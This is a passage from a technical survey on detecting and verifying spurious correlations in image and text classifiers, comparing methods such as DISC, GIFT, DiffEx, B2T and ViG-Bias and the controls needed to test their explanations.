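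On Waterbirds, DISC's top concepts for landbirds were "bamboo", "forests" and "flowerpot". When Wu and colleagues removed "bamboo" and "forest" from the concept bank, DISC returned "canopy", "ground" and "plant", from which most people would still conclude that the classifier relies on land backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

DISC improved the classifiers on all four datasets. The first three columns show worst-group accuracy, and the last shows AUROC, for which chance level is 50%:

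| Training | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Waterbirds | FMoW (satellite images) | ISIC (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.1% | 63.7% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Extra weight on the minority groups | 60.5% | 76.2% | 30.7% | 39.2% |
| DISC | 73.5% | 88.7% | 36.1% | 55.1% |

On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave the minority group extra weight, so the result isn't a fair test of working without group labels. The extra weight alone accounts for about half of the improvement. They trained without group labels on the other datasets, so MetaShift is the more convincing case. On ISIC, DISC did much better than ordinary training but only slightly better than chance.

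Wu and colleagues tested a version of DISC that calculated the sensitivities once, from the ordinary classifier, and kept them fixed throughout training. It did worse than standard DISC on every dataset, and on FMoW and ISIC it also did worse than blending in randomly chosen concepts. They found that removing the strongest correlations could make the classifier rely more on others. An explanation can therefore go out of date during training, especially if you use it to change how the classifier trains.

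DISC needs some bias-conflicting images. If every landbird were in a forest, forests would matter equally in all environments, so their sensitivity would be low, like that of beaks. The clustering also requires a trained classifier, so DISC's explanation only comes during the second training run. DISC then has to relearn the CAVs as the network changes, which adds computation.

### When explanations stop changing

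Another approach is to measure how much a classifier's explanations change from one epoch to the next. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, does this for text classifiers. A gradient-based method, similar to those for saliency maps, measures how much each word or word fragment contributed to a prediction. The drift for one text is

drift = 1 − (rank correlation between the contributions at this epoch and the previous one)

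Dhayalkar averages the drift over the same 500 validation texts throughout training. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which the average drift over a short window, here two epochs, is no higher than the run's median drift.

He trained two small language models to judge whether a film review is positive and, as a separate task, whether a sentence answers a question. He trained each model on each task three times, for five epochs per run. The stabilization point was epoch 3 every time, and accuracy improved by at most one point after that.

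That agreement follows from the settings, which give epoch 3 whenever drift falls steadily. Five epochs give four drift values, because the first epoch has no predecessor. If the values are 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, the median is the average of the middle two, 0.15. The window starting at epoch 3 contains exactly those two values, so it meets the threshold, while the window starting at epoch 2 averages 0.30 and doesn't. Values of 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37 also give epoch 3, although the explanations have hardly stabilised.

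In a second experiment, Dhayalkar planted a shortcut by giving 80% of the training texts a marker that revealed their label. The validation texts had no markers. The share of the explanation that fell on the marker peaked near epoch 3, while validation accuracy remained high. The best accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in the runs without markers, but in practice you wouldn't have a clean run to compare with.

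The explanations revealed the shortcut only to someone who knew which word to measure. The stabilization point was epoch 3 with and without the marker, so it could not be used to detect the shortcut. Low drift means that the classifier keeps using the same words, and those words can just as easily be a shortcut as sensible evidence.

The paper, a draft under review, suggests that stopping at the stabilization point could make a classifier more robust, but its experiments don't test this. To use drift, I'd fix the threshold in advance instead of taking it from the run, and look at which words gain importance as well as how much the ranking changes.

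### Following a concept through the network

*Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tracks where a concept, such as stripes, lies in the embedding space. It collects images that contain the concept and describes the region their embeddings occupy with a simple shape called a capsule. The capsule's axis is the average direction of the embeddings, and its span is the largest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between any embedding and the axis. The capsule also records the lengths of the shortest and longest embeddings.

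Fitting a capsule requires no training, so you can fit one for each concept at each checkpoint and compare them. A change in the axis means the network now represents the concept in a different direction. A smaller span means it represents all images of the concept more similarly.

Tang and colleagues tracked a CLIP model while training it from scratch. Between epoch 10 and the end of training, the span in the last of the five layers they examined shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28, while the spans in earlier layers grew. The axes turned in every layer, which is a good reason to relearn a CAV for a later checkpoint rather than reuse one from an early checkpoint.

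The capsules contain most images of a concept but barely separate them from other images. Across all models and concepts, a capsule fitted to one set of examples contained 94.3% of new examples on average. But for visual concepts, the separation score was only about 0.50 to 0.55. A score of 0.5 means that the capsule contains as many images without the concept as with it. In one CLIP model with a score of 0.551, a capsule that held 94% of the images with a concept would also hold roughly 77% of those without it.

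This is partly because the most distant example determines the span, so one unusual photograph can make a capsule much larger. Tang and colleagues therefore also plot how the examples are distributed inside the capsule. The plot for "stripes" showed two clusters, which the span alone would not have revealed.

For debugging, you would first have to suspect a concept and collect images of it. Even then, a shrinking "forest" capsule would show only that the network represents forests more consistently. The final layer might still not use that representation, so you would need a TCAV score at the same checkpoints to tell whether the forest concept affects the "landbird" prediction.

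## Testing whether the explanation is right

An explanation of a classifier is a hypothesis, whichever method produced it. For example, "the classifier uses water to predict waterbird" has consequences that you can check without the method that suggested it. The tests below are ordered roughly from the weakest to the most demanding, and all of them work best on images that weren't used to find the explanation.

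### Compare images with and without the feature

The quickest test is to take the images of one class, sort them by whether they show the feature, and compare the accuracies. If the classifier relies on water, it should recognise more of the waterbirds on water than of those elsewhere. In this invented example with 200 waterbirds, it does:

| | With water | Without water |
|---|---|---|
| Close-ups | 72 of 80 correct (90%) | 18 of 20 correct (90%) |
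| Distant birds | 8 of 20 correct (40%) | 32 of 80 correct (40%) |
| All | 80 of 100 correct (80%) | 50 of 100 correct (50%) |

The overall gap between images with and without water is 30 points, but water makes no difference among the close-ups or among the distant birds. The classifier has trouble with distant birds, and most of the close-ups show water. The training set needs more distant birds, but someone who saw only the bottom row would look for more waterbirds on land.

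You can avoid this by comparing images that are alike in other respects, as the first two rows do, but you can only match them on factors you have thought of. Checking the other class also helps. If the classifier treats water as evidence for "waterbird", it should misclassify more landbirds when they are in front of water, whereas distance or blur would normally make both classes harder to recognise.

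Waterbirds is an unusually easy case because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds, so the birds on water and on land shouldn't differ much in other ways. CelebA is harder. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that gender in a portrait combines simpler features such as beards, hairstyles and makeup. A classifier that relied on long hair would also miss many blond men, so "man" would correctly describe the people it misses but not the feature it uses.

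Third factors can also arise by chance, especially in small datasets. In datasets of 1,000 images, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to look for a spurious feature they already knew about. In one set of tissue images, the known feature was the colour cast of each hospital's pictures. SpRAy instead grouped images with a black bar across part of them, which happened to occur only with healthy tissue. On CelebA, it often grouped portraits by background colour rather than gender. The classifiers may have used the bar and the background, but a simple comparison by hospital or gender would have mixed the effects of the bar or background with those of the known feature.

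The groups also have to be large enough to measure accuracy reliably. With 11 waterbirds on land, a measured accuracy of about 60% has a standard error of 15 points, so the true figure could easily be 45% or 75%.

### Change the feature and keep the rest

Changing the feature yourself is more convincing. If you replace the land behind a heron with a lake and the prediction changes to "waterbird", the bird's distance can't be the reason, because the bird is the same. On Waterbirds, you can do this by pasting the same cut-out onto another background, but for ordinary photographs you usually need an image generator.

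Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to test shortcuts that BEE had found in a CLIP model further trained on ImageNet. For each shortcut, they generated 1,000 images of an animal and another 1,000 of the same animal with the suspected feature, and checked by hand that the images showed what they should.

| Animal | Added feature | Correct without it | Correct with it | Suspected wrong class, with it |
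|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

Without the added feature, the model never predicted the suspected class. The peafowl result is about as clear as such a test can be. In the other two cases, the model assigned more than half of the images with the added feature to neither the right class nor the suspected one (52.2% and 62.5%). Shrimp seems to lead the model towards "lobster", but that explains only part of the drop. The pasta or the table may explain some of the rest.

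These were new pictures, not edited versions of the old ones. A peafowl next to several firemen may be smaller or partly hidden, which could lower the accuracy by itself. But that is unlikely to make the model predict "fire truck", so the class it wrongly predicts is better evidence for the explanation than the fall in accuracy. I would still want a third set of pictures, showing peafowl with farmers or waiters, to separate the effect of firemen from the effect of people in general.

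The same images misled other ImageNet models, but to very different degrees. With firemen in the picture, AlexNet recognised 4.6% of the peafowl, ResNet-50 30.1% and Swin-B, a transformer, 81.5%. All three recognised every peafowl in the pictures without firemen. A shortcut confirmed in one model is therefore a good hypothesis about another, but its effect there still needs to be measured.

### How GIFT finds and tests an explanation

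BEE's test starts from an explanation that already exists. In *GIFT*, Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024) combine the search for an explanation with the test:

1. For many images, generate a counterfactual image, a version with a small, meaningful change that flips the classifier's prediction.
2. Have a vision-language model describe the difference between the two images in each pair.
3. Give all the descriptions to a language model, along with the predictions before and after, and have it propose explanations for the whole class.
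4. Test each proposal by adding the concept to images that lack it and removing it from images that have it.

The first step depends directly on the classifier, since only changes that flip its prediction count. A single pair is usually ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the prediction flips, the classifier might be detecting red objects, red metal objects or the absence of brown ones, so the third step looks for what many pairs have in common. Both language steps can introduce mistakes, so the fourth step is necessary.

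GIFT first discards concepts that have little connection with the predictions. It measures this connection with directed information (DI), the share of the uncertainty about whether a concept is present that disappears once you know the prediction. DI takes little compute but measures only correlation. For the remaining concepts, GIFT edits the images and counts how many predictions flip.

Suppose you want to test whether forests make a classifier predict "landbird". You have 50 images with a forest and 50 without:

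| Edit | Flips in the expected direction | Flips in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the forest from 50 images | 30 | 2 |
| Add a forest to 50 images | 20 | 4 |

The estimated probability of a necessary and sufficient cause (PNS) is the share of all images that flip as expected, here 50 out of 100, or 50%. The causal concept effect (CaCE) subtracts the flips in the opposite direction:

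CaCE = 50% − 6% = 44%

A large gap between the two numbers may mean that the edits also changed something else, or that the concept's effect depends on what else is in the picture.

Zablocki and colleagues first tried GIFT on 12 classifiers they had trained to follow a simple rule, such as whether a picture contains a purple object. GIFT ranked the true rule first for 11 of them. For the twelfth, which detected red metal objects, GIFT proposed "red object" (PNS 43.9%) and "metal object" (13.6%) separately. When the researchers combined the two by hand, the PNS rose to 61.6%.

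Even the true rules had a PNS well below 100%, ranging from 24.2% for "metal object" to 71.7% for "yellow rubber object". Some edits probably failed or left another metal object in the picture. A low PNS is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, and PNS is better for ranking explanations than for judging one by itself.

The next test used a classifier that labels CelebA portraits as old or young. These are some of the concepts that GIFT linked to "old":

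| Concept | DI | PNS | CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on forehead | 26.4% | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 16.0% | 11.5% |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 61.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% |

Of the single concepts in the table, glasses have the weakest correlation with the prediction but by far the largest effect on it. You would have suspected the hairline first if you had looked only at correlation.

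The classifier may use hairlines and wrinkles despite their low values, because removing one cue at a time can make each look unimportant when there are several cues for the same class. A person whose forehead wrinkles disappear may still have grey hair and a wrinkled neck, which can be enough for the classifier to predict "old". The combinations show this, since glasses and a receding hairline together had more effect than the sum of their separate effects.

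The most difficult case was a classifier that decides from a car's front camera whether the car can turn right. Its developers had planted a fault by training it to answer "cannot turn right" whenever vehicles were on the left. GIFT found "dense traffic in left lane", with a PNS of 47%. Zablocki and colleagues report that other approaches missed the fault, including people who looked through images and predictions, and methods that have a language model list possible biases in advance. GIFT also missed it when the vision-language model captioned each image separately instead of describing the change between images.

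However, plain "dense traffic" scored higher, at 53%. Dense traffic seems like a sensible reason not to turn right, but adding it usually adds cars on the left too. To separate the effect of dense traffic from that of cars on the left, you would have to add traffic only on the right and see whether the predictions still flip.

### DiffEx and the problem of unclean edits

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) presents DiffEx, which starts with a list of features rather than counterfactual images. A vision-language model generates the list from a few images, ordering features from general to specific, for example from "beard" to "goatee". To test a feature, DiffEx edits it into a set of images and measures how much the average class score changes. It tests more specific versions of only the most influential general features, and keeps a specific version only if it changes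 the score more than the general one does.

Adding a collar to an image made a cat-and-dog classifier much more likely to predict "dog". Kazimi and colleagues suggest that collars were more common on dogs than on cats in the training images. DiffEx's measure of influence can miss other faults because it averages the changes in score across images before dropping the sign. A feature that raises the score by 0.3 for half of the images and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half gets an influence of zero, so DiffEx may never try more specific versions of that feature.

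All these tests assume that an edit changes only what you asked for, which Zablocki and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. It is often only roughly true. Raters gave DiffEx's edited faces an average of 3.66 for quality but 3.20 for how well the edits left other features alone. For birds, the ratings were 3.39 and 3.16. An editor that adds glasses may also smooth the skin around the eyes, and one that adds a lake may make the whole picture bluer. In GIFT's results for glasses, the difference between PNS and CaCE means that 4.5% of the predictions flipped the opposite way, from "old" to "young" when the editor added glasses or from "young" to "old" when it removed them.

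A dummy edit is an easy way to check whether editing itself changes the predictions. Suppose the classifier calls 100 photographs of herons on land "landbird", and 60 become "waterbird" when the editor gives them a lake background. The same editor then gives the original photographs a different land background. If 8 become "waterbird", the lake accounts for roughly 52 of the 60 changes. If 50 do, most of the 60 changes came from the editing rather than the lake.

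You also need to check that the edited image still belongs to its original class. If the editor gives the heron a duck's bill while adding the lake, a new prediction may be reasonable. This check matters even more for counterfactual images, where the generator can change the animal itself. For these, Delzer and Bender describe the feedback accuracy. A person looks at each counterfactual image that flipped the prediction and judges whether its true class has changed too, and the feedback accuracy is the share of images for which it has. If it is 30%, the other 70% of flips came from changes that shouldn't have affected the prediction.

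### Look for a case where the explanation should vanish

A convincing explanation should disappear when its cause is removed. If a method gives "sea" as an explanation for a classifier trained on biased photographs, it should stop doing so for a classifier trained on photographs where the sea doesn't help predict the class.

Ciranni and colleagues tried this with SaMyNa, their method for naming a bias from captions and the classifier's errors. On a version of Waterbirds with balanced backgrounds, weak scores for "sea" and "coastal" remained. This may be because a text encoder places words for waterbirds close to words for the coast, so a caption that mentions a gull will resemble "sea" whatever is behind the bird. The classifier may also still have used the background slightly. In either case, a small positive score for "sea" isn't enough to diagnose a shortcut without comparing it with the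 score the same method gives for the control.

Such a control is easy to get wrong because balancing the backgrounds changes the photographs as well as the classifier. A program that only counted words in the training captions would also pass, since "forest" would no longer be associated with landbirds. A stricter test trains one classifier on the biased images and another on the balanced ones, then explains both using the same photographs. Any difference between the explanations must then come from the classifiers.

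The control should otherwise be as similar to the suspect classifier as possible. If you balanced Waterbirds by discarding images, the 56 waterbirds on land would limit you to 224 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier trained on so few would make many more errors of every kind, and "sea" might disappear only because other problems obscured it. Pasting the birds onto new backgrounds keeps the dataset at full size. With ordinary photographs, you could cover the background in grey before training the control, but this only works if you suspect the background and can outline the object.

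A control like this showed that CCE tends to name water for birds even in a healthy network. I would probably choose this control if I could run only one check on a new explanation method.

### Retrain against the named cause

If the explanation is right, training the classifier not to use the named feature should improve its accuracy on the images it used to get wrong. Kim and colleagues tested the keywords that B2T extracts from the captions of misclassified images. They divided the training images into groups according to the keywords and trained the classifier to minimise the error of the worst group, a method called group-robust training.

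| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, with B2T's keywords |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.7% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 90.7% |

The Waterbirds result is close to the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues got with the true group labels. The keywords must therefore have picked out nearly the right images, which you need to repair the classifier.

Improvement on the worst group after retraining doesn't prove that the explanation is complete. The worst group is one of four that the benchmark defines by class and background (or gender). None of these groups consists of blurred birds, so if the classifier also fails on blurred birds, that fault can remain without affecting the result much. The improvement also doesn't prove that the explanation's wording is right. "Bamboo" and "vertical green lines" would select almost the same photographs, so retraining with either would give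 almost the same improvement.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to the keywords, because group-robust training usually uses stronger regularisation (penalties that stop a network from memorising individual images), which can help by itself. A fair comparison repeats the training with the same settings but with randomly chosen groups of the same sizes. Păduraru and colleagues ran a similar control when they retrained with BEE's concepts, and random concepts gave only a small part of the gain on Waterbirds.

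Their experiment also shows when group-robust training can't test an explanation. The training data had no bias-conflicting images, so the groups that the method was supposed to help were empty. Worst-group accuracy was 38.9%, 4.3 points lower than after ordinary training, even though background was certainly the right explanation.

An alternative that requires no training is to add the keywords to the descriptions that CLIP uses to classify images, as in "a photo of a waterbird in the forest". CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 35.2% to 50.3% with BEE's concepts and to 48.1% with B2T's keywords. However, this tests whether the words help CLIP and doesn't involve your own classifier.

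After a successful repair, running the explanation method again on the new classifier can show whether the first explanation missed anything. If "forest" is gone from the list but "blur" is now at the top, the first explanation was correct but incomplete.

### How repairs hold up with few counterexamples

CelebA's training set has 1,387 blond men, which is plenty for repairing a classifier. Delzer and Bender studied what happens when a group has very few images. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on 800 images, with another 200 for validation, and cut the rarest groups to 8 training images and 2 validation images each. The exception was a dataset of microscope images of ovarian follicles, which they left unchanged.

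They then tried five repairs, three of which appear in the table below. Group DRO is the group-robust training of Sagawa and colleagues. RR-ClArC uses a concept activation vector for the spurious feature and penalises the classifier for responding to it:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × (slope of the class score along the concept vector)²

The third, CFKD, generates counterfactual images and has a teacher judge them. If the classifier's prediction flipped but the teacher says the class has not changed, CFKD adds the image to the training set with its original label. This creates new counterexamples, so CFKD needs no group labels.

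The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images. The first four rows are for versions of the data with one rare group, and Group DRO and RR-ClArC had the true group labels:

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Before | Group DRO | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Background brightness | 12.0% | 58.8% | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| CelebA, smiling | Watermark | 1.0% | 42.7% | 65.4% | 84.4% |
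| CelebA, blond | Gender | 40.6% | 43.0% | 66.1% | 67.9% |
| Tissue images | Colour cast | 42.1% | 75.6% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | Size | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

In Delzer and Bender's test, Group DRO had only eight blond men to learn from and gained 2.4 points on the blond-hair task, compared with more than 40 for Kim and colleagues. The explanation was correct in both cases, so a failed repair is poor evidence against an explanation. This isn't quite a fair test of Group DRO, because Delzer and Bender also applied it to trained classifiers that already got every training image right, which left little error to reduce.

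A successful repair can also mislead, by making a wrong grouping of the images look better than the right one. In another version of the smiling task, where the watermark was even more closely tied to the label, Delzer and Bender ran Group DRO once with the true groups and once with groups they had found using SpRAy. SpRAy put 30 images in one of the rare groups, and only 6 of them belonged there. Yet worst-group accuracy fell from 7.3% to 4.8% with the true groups and rose to 40.8% with the SpRAy groups.

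They blame much of this erratic behaviour on the validation images. With two images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right 43% of the time will get both images right in 18% of cases, so if you try dozens of settings, some will look perfect by luck. In the same smiling task, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's groups had a worst-group accuracy of 12.6%. Another of the 20 settings that did best on the validation images would have had about the same average accuracy across the groups as the setting chosen with the true labels, but the validation results gave no reason to choose it.

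CFKD did best overall, with the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. This result is less convincing because Bender helped develop CFKD and because the teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, which you wouldn't have in a real project. A person would have to act as the teacher instead, judging four counterfactual images for each of the 1,000 originals. Even so, if you have only ten counterexamples, making more is probably a better use of your time than dividing the ten between training and validation.

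## Choosing and combining methods

No family of methods covers a whole class, gives its result in words and works during training without extra effort. In this comparison, counterfactuals for single images have their own row because they start from individual mistakes, whereas TCAV scores a whole class:

| | Covers a whole class | In words | During training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | With extra work | No | Yes |
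| Clustering | Yes | With extra work | With extra work |
| Captions | Yes | Yes | With extra work |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | Yes | Yes | With extra work |
| Counterfactuals for single images (CCE, GIFT) | With extra work | Yes | With extra work |

Saliency maps don't clearly deserve a "no" for class coverage, even though each map explains one prediction. SpRAy sorts a class's heatmaps into groups, and you can learn something about the horse class as a whole from a group with its heat on the copyright notice. The "no" for words is harder to dispute. A vision-language model can describe the highlighted region, but the words then come from that model, which can misread the picture.

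Clusters are easier to interpret once they have names. Domino generates candidate names automatically, but about a quarter of the conclusions people drew from its slices were wrong, so using it also means checking each name on new images.

You can pool counterfactuals by counting which concepts recur, as with CCE, or by having a language model summarise many image pairs, as GIFT does. Caption methods need only predictions, so they run on any checkpoint, but you need a checkpoint that still makes informative errors. TCAV requires relearning the concept vector at each checkpoint.

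What you have available often narrows the choice further:

| Method | Gradients or similar | Errors | Concept list | Access to training | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| SpRAy | Yes | No | No | No | None |
| Domino | No | Yes | Phrases | No | None |
| B2T | No | Yes | No | No | Missed images |
| SaMyNa | No | Yes | No | Checkpoints | Selected images |
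| TCAV | Yes | No | Yes | No | None |
| CCE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| BEE | No | No | From captions | Training images | Whole dataset |

If you can only send images to a classifier and read its probabilities, methods that need gradients won't work. *UNBOX* (2026) is designed for this situation. It generates images that the classifier assigns to a class with high confidence, has a vision-language model list five visual details of each, and ranks the details by frequency. On Waterbirds, this produced "branch" for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds. Retraining with groups based on these details gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%.

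### Contests between methods

Kim and colleagues compared B2T with three other methods at identifying which images belong to a bias group, such as waterbirds on land. B2T puts its keywords into phrases like "a photo of a bird in the forest" and uses CLIP to assign each image to the closest phrase. Just Train Twice uses the classifier's confidence, Domino uses its mixture model, and Failure Directions uses a linear classifier. B2T did far better than the others on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and its results were close to perfect.

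This test measures how well a method sorts images by background or gender. Typing "forest" into CLIP would also score well, without ever running the classifier. A method that accurately reflects the classifier's behaviour can lose points. For example, if the classifier confidently recognises a particular heron in a forest, Just Train Twice will treat that image as easy, which is correct for this classifier but counts as a mistake in the test.

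Păduraru and colleagues ran a different contest, in which BEE competed with B2T, SpLiCE and Lg. SpLiCE and Lg, both from 2024, analyse the dataset rather than the classifier. SpLiCE approximates each CLIP image embedding z by a weighted sum of concept embeddings c_i:

z ≈ Σ_i w_i c_i, with most of the weights w_i equal to zero

One method describes each image as a weighted sum of concepts, so a photograph might be represented as 0.5 × "duck" + 0.3 × "bamboo". Concepts with much larger weights in one class than in the others may be spuriously correlated with that class. Lg also breaks the data down into concepts and flags those that occur disproportionately often with one class. Neither method uses the classifier's predictions.

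SpLiCE is also slow. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, measured 339 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for CLIP alone. At that rate, the Waterbirds training set would take 27 minutes and ImageNet's 1.3 million training images about five days. SpLiCE's few concepts also leave out much of the information in CLIP's embeddings. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, a combined accuracy score fell from 69.3% with CLIP's own embeddings to 38.9% with SpLiCE's approximations. Ozdemir and colleagues were promoting a faster rival, EZPC, and ran SpLiCE with its default settings.

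A newer dataset method, *ConceptScope* (2025), learns its concepts from CLIP with a sparse autoencoder and sorts them into concepts that define the class, provide context or indicate a bias. It predicts concepts less well on specialised images, such as those of facial emotions and textures, because it depends on what CLIP has learned.

For the contest, Păduraru and colleagues used the CLIP test described earlier, adding each method's concepts to the class descriptions:

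| Concepts from | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 84.2% | 72.8% | 87.7% |
| B2T | 48.1% | 86.1% | 72.8% | 88.0% |
| SpLiCE | 48.1% | 82.5% | 67.2% | 90.2% |
| Lg | 46.1% | 85.9% | 50.6% | 87.2% |
| BEE | 50.3% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 85.7% |

BEE beats B2T by 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA. Lg's poor result on CelebA may have more to do with wording than with finding the wrong bias. Its list for blond people includes "blonde hair", which names the class itself. BEE filters out such words.

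A two-point lead between BEE and B2T means little, because plain CLIP's score differs by far more between two similar tests. In *ViG-Bias* (Marani, Hanini and colleagues, 2024), plain CLIP scored 51.0% in the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 35.2% in the earlier test. B2T's keywords raised the 51.0% to 55.0%. Phrases with the true group names, such as "a waterbird on a land background", gave 50.3%, slightly below plain CLIP. A correct description of the bias can therefore fail to improve the score in this kind of test.

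### When someone else runs the method

The developers of B2T and BEE each ran the contest that their own method won. For clustering methods, there is a more recent comparison by Konforti and colleagues, although they too were testing a method of their own, CB-SLICE. These are their results for an ordinary network on Waterbirds:

| Method | Top ten images from the failing group | Whole slice from the failing group |
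|---|---|---|
| Domino | 53% | 5% |
| GEORGE | 34% | 15% |
| HiBug2 | 25% | 25% |
| Spotlight | 5% | 5% |
| K-means | 5% | 5% |

Spotlight searches for dense regions of the embedding space where the loss is high, while k-means clusters the embeddings without using the errors. For each failing group, such as waterbirds on land, the scoring picks the slice whose top ten images best match the group. This requires the true group labels, so a user without them would have to work out which slice to look at.

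Domino's first ten images look fairly good, but only 5% of its whole slice belongs to the failing group. It is therefore safer to name the slice from its top images and collect matching photographs yourself than to treat the whole slice as one kind of failure.

Marani and colleagues report 90% for Domino's top ten on Waterbirds, compared with 53% here. Part of the gap is probably because Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training data, where waterbirds on land are rare. Their setup is closer to what you would face in a new project.

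They also found that the expected answer may be incomplete. Their concept-based classifier got about 80% of landbirds on water right, so the background alone did not decide its predictions. In one group of errors, it had wrongly predicted the concept "medium size". About 94% of images with that label show waterbirds, so size was a shortcut too. A method that reported "medium-sized birds" would be right about this classifier, but a benchmark that counts only backgrounds as correct could mark it wrong.

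None of these comparisons tests faithfulness. Testing it would require the control described earlier, in which a method explains two classifiers on the same photographs, one that relies on the background and one that doesn't.

### Which explanations people use best

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues compared different formats with the same task. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV scores and influence functions, which pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. These are the median ratings, from 1 to 5, for whether participants would recommend a dog-breed classifier:

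| Explanation | Healthy network, no warning | Healthy network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, a warning about possible spurious signals seems to have made participants who saw TCAV scores stricter about both the healthy and the defective network, not better at telling them apart. As the paper concludes, the warned TCAV users were the only group whose ratings rejected the defective network. But they rated it one point below the healthy one, the same gap as for TCAV users without the warning and for SmoothGrad users.

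TCAV has a clearer advantage in the measurements without participants. It showed no reliance on the planted signals in healthy networks, whereas saliency maps of healthy networks often highlighted the tag. However, TCAV was poor at detecting the blurred background, even when that was the concept being tested.

A misleading map can be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,150 participants, who studied five examples and then predicted a classifier's output on seven new ones. Participants who saw maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image, and had nothing to do with the classifier, predicted its output less accurately than those who saw no explanation.

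In studies with 818 non-experts, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that showing explicit values for each feature's contribution improved comprehension and the detection of bias. You could do something similar for a heatmap by printing beside it the share of heat that falls on the background. In the same studies, people trusted a biased model less when they understood the visualisation better, so a format that increases trust isn't necessarily good for debugging.

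For text classifiers, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) reports a small study on hate-speech detection. Participants' bias ratings tracked the measured unfairness well when the explanations came from attention weights or from occlusion, which hides a word and measures how the prediction changes. The participants' results didn't always match the automatic evaluation of the same explanations.

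None of these studies tested all four families of methods on the same people, but you can still check whether your own colleagues understand an explanation. *ConEx* (2026), which combines saliency maps with concepts, had 58 participants match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and describe each recognisable concept in one or two words. If two colleagues describe the same cluster with unrelated words, the cluster isn't yet a usable explanation.

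### Captioning only what the classifier looks at

ViG-Bias makes B2T's captions depend on the classifier's heatmaps as well as on which images it misclassifies. It computes a Grad-CAM map for each image, keeps the regions where the map exceeds a threshold, and passes only those regions to B2T. The same masking works for Domino and for FACTS, a clustering method that first exaggerates the classifier's bias with strong regularisation.

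This can only help if the maps highlight the spurious feature. Marani and colleagues checked this on CelebA by outlining the hair and the face (which shows gender) in each portrait and measuring how much each one overlapped the Grad-CAM region. Their measure, intersection over union, divides the shared area by the total area the two regions cover. If the map and the face each cover 10 squares and share 6, the result is 6/14, or 0.43.

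The biased classifier's maps overlapped much more with the face than with the hair, but the test had no unbiased classifier for comparison. Faces are near the centre of these portraits, so a rough heatmap might cover them even for a classifier that uses only hair.

The masking made the discovered groups slightly more accurate. This table shows the share of the top ten images that came from the right group:

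| Method | Waterbirds, whole image | Waterbirds, masked | CelebA, whole image | CelebA, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 90% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| B2T | 92% | 97% | 64% | 70% |
| FACTS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Waterbirds, masking raised the number of correct images in Domino's top ten from 9.0 to 9.2. On the harder NICO++ dataset, it added 4 to 6 points for FACTS and almost nothing for Domino.

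In the CLIP test, keywords from masked images raised worst-group accuracy from 55.0% to 63.1% on Waterbirds, but only from 77.5% to 78.2% on CelebA. On the most biased version of NICO++, it fell from 77.1% to 74.6%, although Marani and colleagues write that it improved on every dataset.

They also retrained a CelebA classifier with groups based on the keywords. Worst-group accuracy was 87.8% with B2T's groups, 91.0% with groups from masked images and 88.4% with the true groups. Guessed groups can't be more accurate than the true ones, so differences of this size must partly come from something other than better explanations.

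ViG-Bias is worth trying when B2T's keywords are vague and the suspected feature occupies a specific part of the image. It can't help with a feature spread over the whole image, such as noise from a particular scanner, and any mistakes in the heatmap carry over to its results. Marani and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a starting threshold. It also makes sense to run B2T on the whole images and compare the two keyword lists.

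### Having a vision-language model judge the maps

A method by Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025), in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, goes from saliency maps to a repaired classifier:

1. Choose the training images on which the classifier is most confident.
2. Compute a saliency map for each and keep only the positive values.
3. Divide the image into regions by clustering the positions of the heat.
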